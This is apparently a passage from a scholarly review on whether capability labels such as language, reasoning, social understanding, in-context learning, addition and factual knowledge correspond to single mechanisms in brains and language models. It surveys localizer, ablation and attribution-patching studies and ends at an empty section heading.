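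Neuroscientists can explain the mind by mechanisms in the brain without accepting that each region has only one function. Weiskopf had argued that such explanations fail when regions have several functions. Bantegnie (2017) replies in *Commentary: Integrative Modeling and the Role of Neural Constraints* that one network can perform several functions, provided that researchers can explain each by what the network's parts do and how they are organized. In Klein's example of a truck, a mechanic can explain both driving and braking by what the same piston does with different valve timing.

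Price and Friston's own work on degeneracy also makes the premise hard to accept. If people can read by either of two pathways, knowing that someone is reading doesn't tell researchers which regions will be active. Price and Friston could reply, perhaps correctly, that reading is not a basic function and that each pathway performs a different basic operation that is enough for reading. But if they can redescribe every counterexample this way, no finding could count against one-to-one mapping, and it becomes a rule for choosing labels instead of a discovery about the brain.

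A more modest revision needs only a much weaker premise, that two different processes should differ in brain activity in at least some circumstances. Lenartowicz and colleagues tested for such differences. Even so, a failure to find a difference could mean that the tasks don't isolate the processes, or that fMRI is too coarse to separate two groups of neurons in the same place. The case against a category is stronger when behavioural evidence also counts against it, as it did for self-regulation.

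Price and Friston drew a broader conclusion than the evidence about the word area supports. The area's responses to braille and colours are a good reason not to describe its function as identifying visual words, but they give no reason to doubt that people have a process for doing this, which could depend on this area together with several others.

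## Do language models have separate parts for language, reasoning and social understanding?

Fedorenko and her colleagues found the brain's language regions using a localizer that compares sentences with lists of non-words. The same localizer works on a language model with almost no changes. Several groups have tried this and other localizers on language models, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they grouped tasks and which controls they used.

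### A language localizer for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words from brain experiments. They recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer, which in Llama-3-8B gives 32 layers × 4,096 entries = 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average activation on sentences and on non-words divided by a measure of how much its activations vary. They treated the units with the highest t-values as the model's language network and set their activations to zero.

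Zeroing the top 0.125% of units, or about 164 in Llama-3-8B, lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The drop, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between average scores divided by their spread), was 0.8, which counts as large. Zeroing the same number of random units gave a drop of 0.1. When the researchers zeroed the top 1% of units in Mistral-7B, it continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% zeroed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

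The selected units also responded to new material much as the brain's language regions do. They were most active for sentences and least active for scrambled non-words, and they responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle think there may be a simpler explanation in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording their values imprecisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer is likely to pick out these units, and that zeroing them would damage every ability. But large activations alone don't raise a unit's t-value, since multiplying all of its activations by 20 leaves the t-value unchanged.

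Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this problem in a study of grammar that used the same selection method. They took grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and selected units twice, using a separate batch of sentences each time. If the method kept finding the same outliers, the two selections would have matched. They shared about 1% of their units, as expected by chance. With the real labels, the overlap for each grammatical phenomenon was between 63% and 95%.

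A more serious doubt is whether "language" is the right name for what the localizer's units do. People with damage confined to their language regions can often still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can no longer understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. If so, the model needs these units to process any text, which is a much broader function than the one neuroscientists assign to the language regions.

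### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

The team then tried two more localizers. For reasoning, they compared 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, using numbers up to 20. In people, this kind of comparison identifies the multiple demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. For social understanding, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about photographs, maps or books that had gone out of date. In one of the belief stories, a family leaves a tied game early and doesn't learn the final score. Neuroscientists use these stories to find the brain's theory-of-mind network.

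In only three of the ten models, zeroing the units picked by the reasoning localizer hurt performance on difficult mathematics problems more than zeroing random units did. Zeroing the units picked by the social localizer had a comparable effect on false-belief questions in four models. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers thought larger ones might be more specialized.

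Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied the same two localizers to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, then tested the models on three sets of false-belief questions and three sets that were mostly mathematical. Zeroing the top units did no more damage than zeroing the bottom or random units, and on one of the mathematics tests, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more damage. On all three social tests, zeroing the units chosen by the arithmetic localizer did more damage than zeroing those chosen by the social localizer.

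The bottom units are a poor control, however. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units least active during the task, but they ranked units by t-value, and the lowest t-values are strongly negative. The bottom units for arithmetic are therefore those that were more active on easy sums than on hard ones. These units may well take part in arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that zeroing them hurts mathematics. But the random units don't have this problem, and zeroing the top units did no more damage than zeroing random ones.

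The localizers are probably a bigger part of the problem. Easy and hard sums both require addition or subtraction, so the contrast between them cancels out anything a model uses equally for both. The remaining difference could be a response to larger numbers. Hard sums also take people more effort, but a transformer runs every token through the same layers however hard the problem is, so there is less reason to expect difficulty to raise activity in a reasoning system.

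The social localizer uses only 20 stories to choose among more than 100,000 units. Selecting the top 1% always returns the same number of units, even if none of them reliably distinguishes stories about beliefs from stories about photographs.

"Mathematics" may also be the wrong name for what the arithmetic localizer is supposed to find. In people, the multiple demand network is active during hard tasks of all kinds, so damage to an equivalent in a language model should also affect performance on difficult social questions. This could explain why damaging the arithmetic units lowered performance on the social tests. But even on mathematics, damaging those units had no more effect than damaging random ones, so there is little reason to think the localizer had found such an equivalent.

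*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used many more stimuli. GPT-5 wrote the 1,400 items, which were modelled on four kinds of brain experiment, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. In the economic games, the target and control items tell the same story and differ only in the question. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he ends up with.

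The team selected at most 1% of units, and only those whose activations differed significantly between the two conditions. As a control, they zeroed units with t-values close to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units. Across 20 models, zeroing the selected units lowered scores on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Brain studies suggest that people also use some of the same regions for both.

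Most of the damage was not specific to the selected units. Zeroing them lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of the team's statistical model, only 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did. The false-belief and economic-game items produced most of this difference. Zeroing the units selected with the communication items, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did no more damage than zeroing the controls.

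"Social" may also be too narrow a label for these units. In the models the researchers tested further, zeroing the units hurt entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, about as much as it hurt the social tests. False-belief stories often require readers to remember where an object is, so some of the units may track objects in stories of any kind. The researchers also found no clear evidence that zeroing the units affected pragmatics more than general language ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on whether their tests measure the right concepts.

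### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

A localizer selects units by how they respond, and a unit can respond to a belief story without affecting the model's answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In one social task, Ali has just won a competition in one prompt and lost it in the other, and the model has to say how he feels.

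Activation patching could measure each neuron's effect, but it needs a separate run for every neuron, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Take the prompts "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", with some made-up numbers:

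1. A neuron's activation is 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, a difference of 2.
2. Raising its activation slightly raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4 times as much, so the gradient is 0.4.
3. The neuron's attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which estimates how much of the preference for "are" the model would lose if the neuron had its activation from the singular prompt.

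A neuron with the same difference in activation but a gradient of 0 scores 0, because its activation changes with the plural but doesn't affect the verb. A neuron with a gradient of 0.4 also scores 0 if its activation is the same on both prompts. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two activations, so it will be wrong if the neuron's effect levels off. Hanna and colleagues, who used a related method, consider the simple version often inaccurate, so they calculated gradients at several points between the two prompts. Han and colleagues point to the simple version's strong results on a standard benchmark, and they also tested the neurons they selected by changing their activations directly. But they calculated attribution only at the last token before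 the answer, which can miss neurons that contribute at earlier tokens, like the ones Yao and colleagues found at the subject of the sentence in pythia-1b.

### How many neurons two tasks share

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. These figures are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of neurons that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If each set has n neurons and they share k of them, the Jaccard index is J = k / (2n − k), and the share of each set that also appears in the other is:

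k / n = 2J / (1 + J)

This is 0.258 / 1.129 ≈ 23% for J = 0.129 and 0.06 / 1.03 ≈ 6% for J = 0.03. In a model where each task has 2,000 selected neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 and two tasks in different domains about 120. Two random selections would share about 2, although this baseline is too low because the important neurons tend to be in the same layers. So tasks in different domains share far more neurons than random selections would, but even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different neurons.

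To see what the neurons do, the researchers selected them on one task and tested them on another. While the model did the second task, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with the ones from that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points if they weren't. The results for each domain, averaged across the models, were:

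| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the largest effect, and because it also has the most tasks, it accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant.

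The losses are also large partly because activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9, and the loss within social reasoning was 1.5 rather than 5.6. The losses on other domains dropped to less than 1 point. The neurons therefore still mattered most within their own domain, but the model could do most of the tasks without them.

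### Whether the four domains depend on the choice of tasks

Han and colleagues conclude that the organization of these models mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned each task to a domain according to the brain network it should engage, but they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested in brains and call the assignments well-motivated hypotheses. They are therefore comparing the models partly with a predicted map of the brain. Assigning formal reasoning to the multiple demand network is also questionable, because that network responds to many kinds of difficult task. A hard enough question about physics or other people might engage it too.

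To check their grouping, the researchers had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone. They compared its groups with their own using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of tasks belongs together. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The score was 0.78, which is good evidence that these tasks fall into groups much like the ones the researchers had chosen. But the researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the result doesn't show that four is the best number.

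It also doesn't show that the groups have the right names. Five of the eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, as in "these dishes" or "the actresses stand", and a sixth requires the singular or plural of a made-up word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units selected for one type of agreement overlapped by 15–23% with units for other types, compared with 6–8% for the rest of grammar. These percentages are shares of each set, so they can be compared with the 23% above but not with the 12.9%.

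Phenomena in most of the other categories that linguists use, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, shared far fewer units with each other. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The "language" neurons that Han and colleagues found may therefore be mostly agreement neurons, and a wider range of language tasks might have shared far fewer neurons.

The results of Hanna and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, including agreement and the use of words like "ever", with five that depend on other abilities, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of objects. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two language-form circuits and 0.11 between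 a language-form circuit and a circuit for one of the other tasks. They concluded that these models have no single network for the form of language.

Hanna and colleagues' figure of 0.15 is slightly higher than the 12.9% that Han and colleagues treat as substantial. The two studies differ mainly in the overlap between groups, which may depend on how much of the model each study counts. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, very close to what Hanna and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because one study counts neurons and the other counts connections between larger parts. But a circuit that has to do most of a task by itself will include much more than the few most influential neurons. The simplest reading is that the most influential neurons are fairly specialized and that tasks share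 much of the rest.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept that circuit intact and replaced the model's other activations with those from an altered prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the altered prompt. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were language-form tasks and 0.14 when neither was, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. An algorithm that grouped tasks by these scores separated the language-form tasks from all the others. So there seems to be a division, although a circuit for one language-form task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

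### Shared words, shared formats and minimal pairs

Tasks in one domain also tend to look alike. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same format, in which the model sees two labelled examples and labels a third, for instance as "floats" or "sinks". Two tasks could share neurons because of their vocabulary or format, even if they need different kinds of reasoning.

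Han and colleagues first grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of similarity. The best measure came from a model trained to represent the meaning of sentences. Its groups scored 0.39 on the adjusted Rand index, half the score of the groups based on neuron overlap. The researchers then controlled for prompt similarity and found that being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap. But the effect was only 0.14 with the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the simpler measures, which suggests that similar meanings explain part of the pattern. None of these measures was designed to isolate the format of the task.

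Second, they ran the whole analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that fails at most of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words, so if vocabulary alone produced the four groups, they should appear there too. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation than it seems, because attribution patching traces what makes the answer change, and GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. It got both right in only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs, whereas random guessing would give 25%.

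A factorial design would separate these explanations better. Researchers could write one set of sentences about melting ice and another about grieving friends, then use each set in both grammar and reasoning tasks. The activity of neurons that serve a type of reasoning should change with the question asked, while the activity of neurons that respond to vocabulary should change with the subject matter.

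Using minimal pairs also narrows what counts as "language". Both prompts in a pair are normal text that the model has to process, so neurons that do this equally for both get an attribution near 0. In an agreement task, most of the remaining neurons distinguish singular from plural. This probably explains why changing the language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only half a point, although most of those tasks were written in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues use "language" for a very different set of components. They compared sentences with non-words, which keeps in whatever a model needs to make sense of text, and they expect a model to fail at every verbal task without those units.

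### Why the studies disagree about reasoning and social understanding

The choice of models can't explain why Han and colleagues succeeded where Jamaa and colleagues failed, since four of the six models in the first study also appear in the second. The methods differ in almost every other respect. Jamaa and colleagues selected residual-stream units by their average response over a whole prompt, zeroed them, and tested the models on benchmarks that looked quite different from the localizer. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect just before the answer, gave them misleading activations, and tested the models on short tasks built much like the ones used for selection. Each of Han and colleagues' choices makes a positive result more likely.

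The studies' results on social reasoning differ less than their conclusions do. When Han and colleagues zeroed the social neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on other social tasks and by 0.6 points on non-social tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found only a small effect beyond that of their control units, and Jamaa and colleagues found none. The evidence for specialized parts is much stronger for formal reasoning, where three different ways of changing the neurons affected formal reasoning 8.9 to 13.3 times as much as other domains.

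### What agreement across models shows

Researchers who scan several people can check whether a region for faces is in roughly the same place in each brain. Neurons in different language models can't be matched by position in this way, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The neurons for the four domains aren't in separate places within a model either. Han and colleagues found most of them in the same middle and late layers, with some of the language neurons in earlier ones.

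Han and colleagues ranked all the pairs of tasks in each model by how much their neurons overlapped. They then compared the models' rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure of how often two rankings put two items in the same order. The average was 0.70, which means that any two models' rankings put two task pairs in the same order about 85% of the time, on average. The pattern is therefore not just a result of how one model happened to be trained.

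Models that agree in this way may still use different mechanisms. For example, two models could each use one set of neurons for both addition and subtraction but calculate the answers differently. The six models also aren't independent tests of the four domains, because they all received the same prompts with the same labels. If a shared format makes the physical tasks overlap in one model, it will probably do so in the others.

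Some neuroscientists think that brains have specialized regions because keeping most neurons quiet saves energy. Training a language model involves no such pressure, so Han and colleagues see specialization there as evidence that it can arise simply because different kinds of processing would otherwise interfere with each other. That is plausible, but if people tend to write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different kinds of documents, a model could instead learn separate neurons for them because its training text was already divided that way.

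The lack of a common anatomy also makes disagreement between models harder to interpret. If a scan fails to show a person's theory-of-mind network, neuroscientists have good reason to suspect a bad scan, because they have found the network in so many other people. When a localizer finds social units in four models out of ten, the other six may organize social reasoning differently, or the four successes may be flukes. Selecting units twice in each model from separate sets of stories, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with sentences, would show whether the localizer finds anything stable. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly tested their units on stories they had held back. For most of their localizers, the units usually distinguished the new stories too. This was true of the communication units, even though disabling them did no more damage than disabling the control units.

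## Does the name of a capability pick out one mechanism inside a network?

"Reasoning" and "social understanding" each cover so many tasks that one mechanism is unlikely to do them all. Narrower names, such as "in-context learning", "addition" and "factual knowledge", seem more likely to pick out one mechanism. Interpretability researchers have studied these three closely and found components that seem responsible for each. But they disagree about which components matter or what those components do, and some of the disagreement comes from the names.

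### Two measures of in-context learning

A language model can use the earlier part of a text to do better on the later part, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning and measure it in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model completes a task correctly after seeing a few examples, such as continuing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima". The other is how much better the model predicts ordinary text as the text goes on.

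*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes both definitions of in-context learning and uses the second, because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. It compares the model's average loss at the 50th token of a text with its average loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, for example, the typical probability of the right token has risen from about 5% to about 7%. The paper accepts that this measure doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

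They credit much of the improvement to induction heads, which repeat patterns from earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to that position and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

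The evidence came from 34 models. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning, measured by loss, improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they graded that evidence as medium.

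Literal copying can't produce "Lima" in the example above, because the word hasn't appeared yet. Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might also complete patterns by matching similar tokens instead of identical ones. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified another candidate, a set of attention heads whose average activity over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, acts as a compact signal for that task. Adding the signal to the model's activations makes the model do the task without any examples. Only some of these function-vector heads also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

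In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on each role and compared the top 2% for each. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, and the top heads for one role typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. A researcher who ablates many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and may attribute the damage to the wrong kind.

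To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did, while ablating the function-vector heads lowered it substantially. On the loss measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason earlier researchers reached a different conclusion.

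Part of the explanation may be that the loss measure is a subtraction, like the contrast in a brain scan, so it cancels out anything that helps equally at both positions. Suppose head A improves predictions throughout a text and head B improves them only later on. With made-up numbers:

| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
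| Without head A | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Without head B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing head A does more damage overall, but the measure does not count that damage. Head A could be using the context at both positions, since a model can learn a lot from 49 tokens.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It found the same split between the two measures in three other models. After the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads hurt predictions early in a text more than ablating induction heads did, but induction heads became more important later in the text. A measure that subtracts late loss from early loss tends to favour heads that become more important later.

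On a different test, induction heads can again appear most important. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn artificial token sequences from the context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) lists several more types of head that researchers have linked to in-context learning, including heads that copy whole words and heads that extract relations or match abstract patterns.

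The two main types may also be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads could be important for acquiring few-shot learning even though they contribute little to it in a trained model. Anyone asking which heads are "responsible" for in-context learning would then have to specify whether they mean during training or in the finished model.

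This closely resembles the problem of deciding whether two psychological tasks measure the same capacity. The ambiguity comes from using one name for both measures, but it is easier to deal with here because researchers can apply both to the same model. Once they choose one measure, the results are fairly consistent across the larger models.

### Three accounts of addition

Researchers agree on what it means to add 36 and 59 correctly, so differing definitions can't explain why they disagree about how models do it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts most earlier work into two camps, those who find an algorithm and those who find a collection of rules of thumb.

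In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that the four models they studied do arithmetic by combining rules of thumb. When a model answers "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this last stage. One of them is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. This neuron alone is only a weak hint, but if a second neuron favoured numbers ending in 8 and a third favoured numbers between 140 and 160, only 158 would fit all three.

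The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types. When they zeroed every neuron of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems covered by that type's rule, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and argue that the models use an algorithm called the Clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the basic idea with a small network trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The network places numbers around a circle, so adding a number means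 turning by a certain angle.

On a dial with ten marks, a number's position gives its last digit. The number 36 sits at mark 6, and turning it on by 59 takes it to mark 5. On a dial with 100 marks, the same turn takes it from 36 to 95. If a dial has T marks, two values are enough to record where the number a sits on it:

cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T)

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks the number's size. Each circle takes two values and the line takes one, which makes nine. To test whether GPT-J uses these values to add, they replaced its activations at the last token with a reconstruction based only on the nine values for the sum. At some layers, this preserved the right answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 values. They think the neurons in layers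 14 to 18 combine the positions of the two numbers into a position for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

To combine two positions, a network could use identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model, and they say the Clock may be only one of several methods it uses. They have strong evidence that the model represents the sum in this form, but much less evidence about how it computes the sum.

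Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 in two ways at once. Some features estimate the answer at roughly 92. Others work out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The two results combine to give 95. When researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has a different last digit but about the same size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

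These accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that favours even answers follows a dial with two marks, and one that favours answers ending in 8 follows a dial with ten. Claude's last-digit features work much like the ten-mark dial, and its size features resemble the neurons that respond to a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that, for individual neurons in GPT-J, waves with the same four periods predicted the neurons' inputs well enough to give about 75% of the performance obtained with the real values. A neuron can therefore count as a heuristic in one study and as part of a clock in the other.

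Each description also partly reflects what the researchers were looking for. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic from patterns of activity, and they warn that this may have imposed human categories on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the dial with 100 marks partly because people count in tens. So even after researchers agree on the capability, they face the ontology problem again when they choose terms to describe the mechanism.

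Translating one account into the other leaves some disagreement. In the Clock, the model must represent the sum before it can read off the answer, whereas in a bag of heuristics, many neurons independently push the model towards the answer, in no particular order. Some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, also don't fit any regular wave. Nikankin and colleagues argue that wave-like features are only part of a more complex mechanism. That seems the safest reading of the evidence, since Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow for other methods.

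### The same neurons under different names

Models may also use different mechanisms because they split up numbers differently. The models in both studies treat a number like 226 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2-9B splits it into digits and needs extra processing to combine them. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only on addition and found that it handled each digit position in a separate stream, with different methods for different positions. So "addition" doesn't pick out one mechanism across all networks, just as "reading" doesn't pick out one pathway across all brains.

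The name can also be too narrow within a single model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B both ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Mathematicians would call the month question modular arithmetic, because the numbers wrap around after 12. The model's activations for months form a circle, so the researchers had good reason to expect the model to find the answer by moving around that circle.

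To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by finding the part of the activations that carries the result and copying it between prompts. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from the month question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, which the model also uses for weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups that match dials of different sizes, which fits the Clock account well.

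The same model answers questions about weekdays, months and hours with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, but it can't reliably do explicit modular arithmetic with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24. A mathematical classification would group the explicit modular problems with the weekday, month and hour questions, and put ordinary addition in a separate category.

Similarly, Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation. To predict that volume 36 of a journal whose count starts from 1959 appeared in 1995, the model has to add 36 and 1959, although the text doesn't mention addition.

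The broader name "arithmetic" has the opposite problem, because it covers several partly separate mechanisms in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation, so they treated each operation as having its own circuit. This breadth, and the fact that "addition" leaves out some of the tasks that one mechanism performs, are good reasons to revise the task categories, but they don't suggest that addition is a fiction. "Adding two numbers" is a very good description of what the 28 neurons do, as long as it includes problems without a plus sign.

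### Knowledge neurons that also handle grammar

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a language model stores a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, in a handful of "knowledge neurons". To find them, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to the right answer and kept those that contributed strongly across many wordings of the fact. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely without changing most other predictions.

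In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They used pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", which differ only in whether the word before the noun agrees with it. In BERT, the method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every pair that used "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

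The method adjusts its threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number it finds is not a discovery, either for grammar or for facts. The repeated appearance of the same plural neuron is more informative, and so is the fact that suppressing it also lowered the probability of "several" and "both", which the researchers hadn't used to find it.

It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but isn't a plural word, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choice. At most, the share of pairs in which it preferred the right word fell from 100% to 94.8%. In an earlier evaluation by other researchers, the same kind of edit to factual answers succeeded in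 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

If the method finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar as readily as for facts, finding them is no evidence that the model has a special store for facts. As a reverse inference, the result has a Bayes factor of about 1. Niu and colleagues propose that the neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. They add that someone who knows a fact should recognize it when it is reworded, but when a model is edited to change a fact, the change often fails to carry over to synonyms or reversed statements.

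Their stronger suggestion, that facts and grammar depend on one mechanism, doesn't follow as easily. The method found neurons that responded to grammatical number, and nobody would expect those neurons to produce "Ottawa". Facts and grammar could be equally easy to locate and still depend on different mechanisms. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues compared also suggest some division between the two. The argument from synonyms also relies on a strict standard, since people who know that dentists treat toothache may not recognize the word "odontalgia".

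Dai's label "knowledge neurons" would also fit neurons for grammar if knowing a language counts as a kind of knowledge, but it would then be much less informative, as the label "sensorimotor integration" was for the brain's word area. Dai's label would no longer distinguish these neurons from most of the others that help to predict the next word.

Calling a fact "localized" in part of a network can mean that the part contains information about the fact, that the part causally affects whether the model produces the fact, or that a researcher can rewrite the fact by editing a small set of weights there. As of August 2026, no study had rigorously measured all three for the same knowledge, so researchers who disagree about where a model keeps its facts may not be contradicting each other. The neurons that a localization method selects can also differ between two wordings of the same fact.

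### Categories from test scores

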